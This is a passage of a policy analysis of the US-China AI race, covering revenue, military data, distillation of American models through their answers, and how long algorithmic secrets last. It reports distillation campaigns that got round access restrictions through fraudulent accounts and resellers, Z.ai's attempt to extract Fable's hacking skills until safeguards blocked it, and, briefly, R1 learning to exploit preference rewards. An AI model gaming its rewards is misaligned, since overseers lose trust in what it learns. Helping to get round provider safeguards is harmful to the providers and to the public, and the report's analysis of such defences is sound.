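### Do Chinese developers have too few customers?

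Chinese developers earn far less than American ones. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing* (2026) estimates annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese companies together had about $10.5 billion, a tenth of the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The gap in usage is probably smaller than the gap in revenue, because Chinese models are cheaper. In January 2026 a million tokens cost $1.20 from Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 from GPT-5.2, according to Luong. If all Chinese developers charged a quarter of American prices, they would sell about 40 percent as many tokens for a tenth of the revenue. Prices have since risen, but demand has grown anyway. Z.ai doubled its average price in 2026 while its usage grew more than 40-fold, according to Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026).

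Chinese developers are also gaining customers abroad. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that Z.ai earned only 9.8 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China. Huxiu now puts the share at about 40 percent. At one point in mid-July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026).

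Much of the use of open-weight models produces no data for the companies that built them, because users' requests go to whoever hosts the model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter in August 2026 and published its weights at the same time. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports that within 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic had fallen from 88 to 22 percent and 26 competitors were offering it. It also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

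Open weights therefore weaken the data flywheel, but the lost subscription revenue probably matters more than the lost data, because it would help pay for chips whether or not the conversations were useful for training. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at only 15 to 20 percent of American investment.

Luong argues that China's factories give it a second feedback loop, in which cheap open models let manufacturers use AI widely and the machines then produce data that improves the models. In one Guangdong factory, camera data helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. The saving is modest, and footage from one production line may be of little use on another. The argument is more convincing for robots, because there is no internet-scale collection of recorded robot movements to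 learn from, but Chinese companies such as AgiBot have published some of their training data. A lead built on this data would also be in manufacturing and robotics, and a country could hold it while its general-purpose models remained behind.

### Submarines and drones

Military sensor data is the strongest case that data can give a lasting advantage. For example, a navy might have spent decades recording the sounds of another country's submarines. Nobody sells such recordings, so a third country that wanted its own would have to send ships and wait years for enough encounters.

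The archive stays useful for as long as those submarines remain in service. If their owner replaces 5 percent of the fleet each year with boats that sound different, the share that the archive still covers after *T* years is 0.95ᵀ. It takes

ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5 years

for that share to fall to half. The older recordings can't be made again, so a rival that starts late may never catch up on the older boats.

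By the same calculation, drone footage goes out of date much faster. If an army changes half its drone designs every six months, an archive covers only a quarter of the designs in use a year later. Staying ahead depends on constantly collecting new footage, which usually requires fighting a war. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered about two million hours of video from drone crews. Ukraine builds no frontier models, but it can choose which allies may train on that footage.

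Military data is also narrow. CSET concludes that commercial data and models transfer poorly to military uses because military uses depend on particular environments. *The Geopolitics of Data* gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would gain little from civilian driving data. Military data such as sonar recordings likewise won't make a model better at programming or chemistry.

A state also cannot always use the data it owns. Taddeo, Kot and Nebe argue that defence institutions should make more use of battlefield data to develop AI. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Board (2024) found that work on data was confined to silos and called access the central obstacle. Goldman and Grossman (2026) define "analytic superiority" to include processing data and building and deploying models, as well as collecting data. A navy that does all of this well could stay better than its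 rivals at finding submarines for a decade or more, even if its country had fallen behind in frontier AI.

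## Copying a model through its answers

A developer can keep its training data private and still give away much of the data's value, because a model's answers contain a good deal of what the model learned. A rival can train its own model on those answers, a technique known as distillation. The US government now calls distillation central to how Chinese companies keep up.

### What a student learns from a teacher

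In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, perhaps 60 percent for "red", 30 percent for "crimson" and 10 percent for all the others together. Training pushes the student's probabilities *q* towards the teacher's *p* by reducing

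loss = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum runs over all words *w*. The loss reaches zero when the two models agree completely.

A customer who buys access over the internet usually sees only the words the model chose. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders therefore can't distil in this strict sense. They instead train the student to predict the teacher's text, which is a kind of synthetic data. Each word carries less information than the full probabilities would, so copying takes more words.

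The most valuable text is often the *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the student how to reach the answer. The teacher can also write practice tasks and grade answers, and the grades can serve as rewards when the student practises. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria.

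A model trained on another model's answers easily picks up its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data did not cover.

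Reasoning traces can transfer real skill, at least to a model that has already had extensive training. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The training took less than half an hour on 16 H100 GPUs. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers to 15.

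DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 has a more informative comparison. DeepSeek trained one copy of a similar Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first copy scored 47 percent on the same competition, the second 72.6 percent and R1 79.8 percent. The second copy came close to R1, which has twenty times as many parameters, but didn't surpass it. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

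Copying also saves the least compute in reinforcement learning. The student has to make its own attempts at each task, because the training corrects the student's own tendencies. A teacher can supply tasks and grades but not those attempts, and Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the compute. The copier also never receives the teacher's weights or training methods, so it has to collect new answers whenever the teacher improves.

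A student model can still overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Anthropic was distilling its own model and had the weights, the methods and the chips.

### The accusations

The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions by using resellers that hide who the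 customer is.

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, and not a supplement to it. They also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. (DeepSeek had said itself that the figure covered only the final run.)

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. According to Just Security, it said that DeepSeek's staff had written programs to collect American models' answers automatically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives much larger totals:

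| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In February, Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in total. Part of the increase may reflect better detection.

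The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collected the earlier figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Its headline total of at least 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's disclosures up to June. SCSP warns that these counts are a provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic is best placed to count the exchanges because it has the logs, but it also competes with the companies it accuses.

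The companies did not necessarily use every exchange with Claude as a training example. Z.ai used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Forwarding these requests also exposed other people's secrets to an American company. DeepSeek's traffic included working passwords for a Russian government database, and Moonshot's included surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic believes was linked to China's military.

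Even so, the volumes are large enough to matter. Lambert estimates that the exchanges in the February disclosure, most of them MiniMax's, totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, was trained on about 20 billion tokens of comparable examples. At $4.81 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5.2 in January 2026, 400 billion tokens would cost less than $2 million.

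The agencies infer from this scale, and from the campaigns' sophistication, that distillation is the core of Chinese model development, but neither shows how much the copied answers improved the models. Lambert reports many cases in which training on a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. A company can also buy a huge amount of data that adds little. To support their claim, the agencies would need to compare models trained with and without the copied answers, and the advisory contains no such comparison.

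### American models that came out too late

The dates in the advisory's case against DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but eight of the twelve models came out after R1. Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, both after the period the agencies give.

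DeepSeek kept updating both models, releasing a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 that December. Answers from GPT-5 could have gone into V3.2, so the accusation may be true of later versions. But most of the listed models cannot explain the original R1, which did more than any other model to convince people that China had nearly caught up. The obvious model to copy for R1 would have been o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time. Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, but the agencies don't list o1.

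Their list for Moonshot is odd in a different way, because it includes OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-20b, whose licence doesn't forbid training on the model's answers.

These errors look like careless drafting. They don't refute the broader charge, which Anthropic's logs support in much more detail, but they make the advisory a poor source on how much copying contributed to any particular Chinese model.

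### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The September advisory repeats the charge that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

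Customers could use Fable 5 on only about 18 days of the five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but the export-control order kept it offline for everyone from 12 June to 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Eighteen days is long enough to collect training data. At its average of 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have had 4.5 million exchanges in that time. If a fifth of them had been with Fable, Moonshot would have collected 900,000 examples, more than DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen model. Companies can also redirect such traffic quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

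Training on the answers can be quick too. All of DeepSeek V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. Post-training has since grown much larger, but a final round of tuning could still take only a few days.

There was not enough time for pretraining, which takes weeks or months. Fable's answers could therefore have improved a nearly finished model, perhaps in how it plans long tasks, but could not have supplied its broad knowledge or much of its reinforcement learning. K3's performance can also be explained without Fable. On Epoch AI's index, K3 reached a level that American models had passed on 5 March, three months before Fable came out. If Moonshot needed another model's answers to reach that level, it could have used the Opus models, which were available for much longer.

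Anthropic's September report supports the same conclusion. Only one of its cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. For Moonshot, the report describes a ten-day sample of almost 300,000 forwarded requests, the vast majority to Opus. Moonshot could have got Fable's answers another way, such as by buying saved conversations, and the White House may have evidence it hasn't published. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude, but it is doubtful that Fable contributed much to K3.

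### The Chinese replies

The Chinese embassy called the White House's general accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Commerce Ministry responded to the charge about K3 by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and added that distillation is widespread in both countries, in a statement that CSET published as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as cover for a new round of technology controls. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed reported them.

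The ministry is right that distillation is normal. American developers constantly distil their own models, and Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method AI researchers use day to day. The White House accepts this too. In July, Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" and objected only to large-scale, covert copying.

It is unclear whether copying a model through its answers is legally theft. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, described it as a breach of contract, since American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Using fake identities and stolen payment cards, as Anthropic says the resellers do, is more serious. It makes the access fraudulent but doesn't determine who owns the answers.

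### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese companies' post-training results, and does not expect anyone to easily measure its effect on their lag in months. Anthropic believes the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part" on American models. It also reports from its own research that distillation significantly improves a student model's coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it published no figures for those gains.

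The timing gives the sceptics some support. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. Most of that fall came before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns. By November 2025, after a year of alleged copying, the gap had grown to about 9 points. This is weak evidence, because nobody was looking for distillation in 2023 and the gap might have grown faster without it. SCSP cautions that convergence "does not establish causation".

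Chinese developers do better than the earlier formula for lag and compute predicts from their country's share of chips, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.9 in effective compute. Distillation could account for the whole difference, but so could chips rented abroad or a more even division of chips among American companies. If distillation doubled Chinese developers' effective compute, ending it would lengthen their lag by about three months.

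Skills vary widely around that average. Z.ai targeted hacking skills specifically and turned to other models when Fable's safeguards got in the way. A country that needs one narrow ability may gain far more from copying than these estimates suggest. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications. The review found that several institutions linked to the military had trained their own systems on American models' answers.

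### Detection, hidden reasoning and sanctions

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Detection is hard because a single request often looks innocent. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. However, the Forum's companion brief notes that every common method of collecting reasoning also has harmless uses. Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts rather than in single requests.

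Banning accounts has not stopped determined copiers. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to a second set. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls. A copier may not need an account. SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude, and Martindale, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), considers this route particularly hard to close. A company that alters its answers to suspected copiers risks selling a worse product to honest customers it has misidentified.

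Hiding the reasoning has shown better results. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, and its newest models prevent developers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the full version. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that such methods cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. That figure can include only extraction that Anthropic detects. If Alibaba's exchanges fell by the same proportion, 1.5 to 15 million would remain over three months, still more than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Copiers would also still get Claude's final answers and the actions it takes.

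These defences also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance for developers that the editing restriction breaks some legitimate software. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but that customers may have to pay for blocked ones. In a service with 100 million requests a day, 0.1 percent would be 100,000 requests.

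*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that companies can't solve the problem without government help. Sharing intelligence between them is the easy part, and the White House offered to do this in April. Sanctions are harder to use well because they punish a company after it has trained its model, and if the company has published the weights, anyone can keep running them. The threat of sanctions might still deter a company with a large business abroad, such as Alibaba. But sanctions would need better evidence than the September advisory provides, and China has threatened countermeasures. Anthropic and Lambert disagree about how much distillation matters, but both think restricting chips is more important. Lambert thinks limiting chip sales would do far more than limiting access to models, and Anthropic adds that a company copying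 a model needs chips to use the answers it collects.

### Selling access or withholding it

The surest defence is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. A company that relies entirely on copying must wait until the teacher is on sale, so its lag is at least

time the leader holds the model back + time to collect answers and train on them

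If the leader holds each model back for four months and the copier needs two, the copier stays at least six months behind.

Holding a model back, however, means giving up sales that help pay for the chips on which the American lead mostly depends. Customers abroad who can't buy an American model may build their products on a Chinese one, and the United States would then lose influence as well as sales. Lambert thinks no leading company will soon stop selling developers direct access to its models. Even restricting customers to a company's own applications would not fully prevent copying, since the agencies report that MiniMax distilled Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool.

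A company can avoid part of the dilemma by keeping its strongest model private and using it to train a cheaper one for sale. Lambert says that leading developers already use internal models to generate training data in this way. Customers still get a capable product, but rivals can copy only the cheaper model. The company gives up some revenue because its product is weaker than it could be, and the arrangement works only if domestic competitors don't sell something better.

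## How long algorithmic secrets last

A rival that copies a model's answers still lacks the methods behind them, and the company that built the model has good reason to keep those methods secret. Whether they can give a country a lasting lead depends on how long they stay secret and how many months of progress each one is worth.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, into three groups. The first improves training, as the transformer did. The second improves a model after pretraining, as does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The third makes finished models cheaper or better to run, as does speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. Weights, raw data and knowledge that is already public don't count as insights.

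### What makes a secret hard to keep

The RAND study lists six properties of an insight. Four of them affect how easily it leaks: size, access, medium and observability.

Small insights are the hardest to protect. For example, some models solve problems better when the prompt includes the words "let's think step by step", and anyone can remember that. A complete training system is easier to protect because it can take tens of thousands of lines of code.

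Access means how many employees need the insight to do their work. Engineers who run large training jobs have to work with ZeRO, a 2019 technique that fits larger models by splitting the values training keeps in memory across many chips. By contrast, a finding about the best balance between model size and data can stay with the few people who plan those training jobs.

An insight's medium is where it exists, such as code, documents, engineers' heads or model weights. A mixture-of-experts design exists in all four, so anyone who steals the weights also gets the design.

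Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. Customers notice if a model thinks for a minute before answering, but they can't see gradient clipping, which keeps training stable by limiting the size of each correction.

The other two properties, transferability and shelf life, affect how valuable the insight is to a rival. RLHF transfers easily because it works on almost any language model. FlashAttention speeds up the transformer's central calculation by reducing traffic to and from a GPU's memory. It transfers less easily because a developer using Huawei's chips would have to rewrite it.

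An insight's shelf life can end without a leak. Tricks for training LSTMs lost most of their value when developers switched to transformers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They note that some advantages last weeks and others might last years, but they don't estimate a typical duration.

### Losing a secret without a theft

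Companies have often published their methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, of which companies had published 29. One company can also end another's secret by publishing the same finding. In March 2022, Google's DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which showed that developers should train smaller models on more data. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this.

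Employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes constant movement between AI companies, which also lose the institutional knowledge of teams that have worked together for years. Employees who stay may also share secrets. Shlegeris hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers have occasionally volunteered what seemed to be important secrets.

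Researchers changing jobs probably spread secrets faster within the United States than from there to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. A method can therefore spread among American companies while remaining secret from Chinese ones for a time.

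A rival can also work out a method independently, and a product launch helps by showing that the result is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first one did. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information.

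### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case is the reasoning model. OpenAI announced one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace. Charts showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more thinking time. On a 2024 mathematics competition, o1 solved an average of 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

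OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the practice tasks or the rewards. It showed a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but did not have detailed instructions for reproducing it.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days later and published a recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Software gave each a reward of 1 if the final result was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus a reward for using the required format. It then compared each reward *r* with the others in the group:

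advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the questions have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

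DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. R1-Zero's score on the competition that OpenAI had used rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, slightly above o1's. The model also learned to write longer reasoning and check its own work without being shown how. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used further training to produce the final R1.

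Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, excluding the base model. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, or about three days on V3's cluster of 2,048 chips.

American officials had a different explanation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages it used to train the base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Those pages can't have contained much of o1's reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden it.

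Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, could not rule out that DeepSeek had copied some answers, but said that other laboratories' replications suggested the method worked without copying. The replications matter more than DeepSeek's denial for judging how long algorithmic secrets last, because even if DeepSeek did copy, other developers could now train reasoning models without doing so.

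OpenAI was ahead for longer than the four months that its secret is often said to have lasted. Shlegeris traces the method back to an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which existed by November 2023, so OpenAI had at least the beginnings of it 14 months before R1. For the first ten of those months, rivals had no product to learn from.

Reconstructing a method from a product may also take longer than those four months suggest. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. It was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics and may have needed only encouragement. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI did not realize it had an important secret, because it assumed other companies knew about the method.

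### Fluid ideas and unwritten know-how

Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls the rapid spread of AI methods "idea fluidity". Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers on the main preprint server in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. A Google engineer responded in a leaked memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." DeepSeek later combined Western techniques to build R1, and other Chinese companies built on R1 within months. Dotterrer concludes that a country should try to stay ahead by putting new methods to use faster than its rivals.

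These examples show that *published* ideas and leaked weights spread quickly. The transformer, chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF, which Dotterrer also cites, didn't stay secret for long because their inventors described them in papers. The number of papers isn't useful evidence either, because it doesn't show what the leading companies leave out. The examples are also a biased sample, because outsiders mostly hear about a secret after it gets out, so a method that OpenAI had kept to itself since 2023 would not appear in anyone's list.

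Leading companies now disclose less, as OpenAI did when it announced o1. Some models also stay inside the company for months, during which rivals can't use them and so can't infer anything from their behaviour. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be available for months.

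Shlegeris nevertheless estimates that working inside a leading company is worth only about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is an informed guess, since he has many friends at these companies, but it concerns information useful for AI safety. An engineer in Beijing who wants to build a rival model might give a much higher figure.

Publishing a method may not be enough to spread it if success depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and never write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists did not test a copy until 1949. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that imitation has become harder as weapons have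 become more complex. Germany soon built its own version of Britain's Dreadnought battleship before the First World War, but a century later China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

AI methods should be easier to imitate than bombs or jet engines. Much of the know-how is in code, which can be copied exactly, and a researcher can test a small change in hours. DeepSeek's paper also shows that developers can write down many of the details that a newcomer would otherwise learn by trial and error. In the last stage of R1's training, for example, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit those rewards when trained on them for longer.

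Running thousands of chips together looks more like building jet engines, in that it depends on tacit knowledge. Even Huawei's engineers could not get DeepSeek's R2 to train on Huawei's chips. Dotterrer also accepts that applied engineering knowledge is tacit and specific to each organisation, although he is discussing the adaptation of models for military use.

A persistent gap between companies would be good evidence that some know-how doesn't spread from one to another. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 percent of the variation in model performance to differences between developers. But they assume that each developer's advantage stayed constant over the two and a half years they studied, so their results can't show how quickly such advantages fade.

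### The chips needed to rediscover a method

A rival that cannot learn a method from others needs chips to run its own experiments. For each of the 36 techniques, Barnett estimated the computing needed by adding up the amounts reported in the paper behind it. The experiments for the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. One H100 could do that in a little over a day. The technique that needed the most computing, which trains a model to predict several words at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much.

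Nine of the techniques needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. Some still required many chips at once. One method of dividing a model among GPUs needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s, since an engineer can't test how well a thousand chips work together with only ten.

Barnett asked how many techniques researchers could have developed under a strict limit on computing. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and a cap of eight H100 chips would also have ruled out about half. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress.

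Newer techniques have tended to use more computation, however, which the average doesn't show. All eight techniques from 2024 in Barnett's catalogue used more than GPT-2, which took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. They include the mixture-of-experts design and the more compact attention mechanism that helped make DeepSeek-V3 cheap. Among techniques that needed substantial computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical one will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

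Leading Chinese developers have enough compute for even 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would take 17 days to do that much computation at the speed they reached in training. Researchers with few chips would probably also design experiments that use less compute than the ones Barnett counted.

But Barnett's figures cover only experiments that the researchers reported. They leave out failed attempts, which can cost far more, and most of the later work to confirm that a technique still helps in large models. They also exclude post-training and anything that companies have kept secret. The time to find a method is roughly

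search time = ideas to test × compute per test / compute available for experiments

Suppose the leader tests 70 ideas before one works. A follower with a seventh of the leader's chips would need seven times as long to test the same 70. If the leader's product launch lets the follower rule out 60 of them, both searches take the same time. A hint can therefore make up for a large shortage of chips, and a company that conceals even the existence of a method forces the follower to do the full search.

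Followers that get hints about a leader's methods still need to run experiments. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far fewer chips than the leading American companies, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A follower may also miss methods whose benefits appear only at a scale it can't reach.

### How many months a secret is worth

The formula for converting a handicap into a lag also gives the value of a secret. Suppose a secret method lets its owner achieve the same result with a third of the compute. A rival without it reaches the owner's present level after ln(3) / ln(*G*) years, where *G* is the yearly growth in the rival's effective compute:

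| What grows for the rival | Growth per year | Time to make up a threefold secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 15-fold | 4.9 months |
| Chips only | 5-fold | 8.2 months |
| Methods only | 3-fold | 12 months |

A secret is worth more than twice as much against a rival whose chip supply has stopped growing than against one whose supply is still growing. Secrecy and export controls therefore strengthen each other, and anyone who expects the controls to fail should also expect less from secrecy.

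These figures measure the size of the lead, not how long it lasts. In the first row, the secret puts its owner about five months further ahead of a rival for as long as it holds. Those five months disappear once the rival has the method and has trained a model with it. Even if the rival learns everything on the day of release, it still has to train that model, which gives the owner some extra time. In Epoch AI's example, the final training run takes about three months.

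A leader can keep its advantage only by finding new secrets. Suppose that it makes all the improvements in methods, which together add a factor of three a year, and that each reaches the rival's models after *s* months. Its advantage in methods is then worth

*s* × ln(3) / ln(15) ≈ 0.41 × *s*

months of lead. With the four months between o1 and R1, that comes to less than two months. Chinese models have recently been four to eight months behind, so secrets that last only this long would explain a minority of the lag. If methods improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the result is still only about two and a half months.

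If companies kept each method secret for 14 months, as OpenAI arguably did with reasoning, the lead would be nearly six months. Part of that lead would exist only inside the companies, since OpenAI's customers gained nothing from its reasoning method until o1 came out. All these estimates overstate the lead, because Chinese developers also find methods of their own.

### When AI does the research

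AI tools can bring independent discoveries closer together in time. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a graduate student at MIT and two cryptographers in the University of California system who separately worked on the same question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and submitted their papers three hours apart. One case is weak evidence, and both teams already knew the problem was open, whereas a company's secret might answer a question that nobody else has thought to ask.

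In the economic model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes each company better at combining ideas from distant fields. But it also helps competitors and can draw more of them into research, so an innovator may have less time to profit before someone displaces it.

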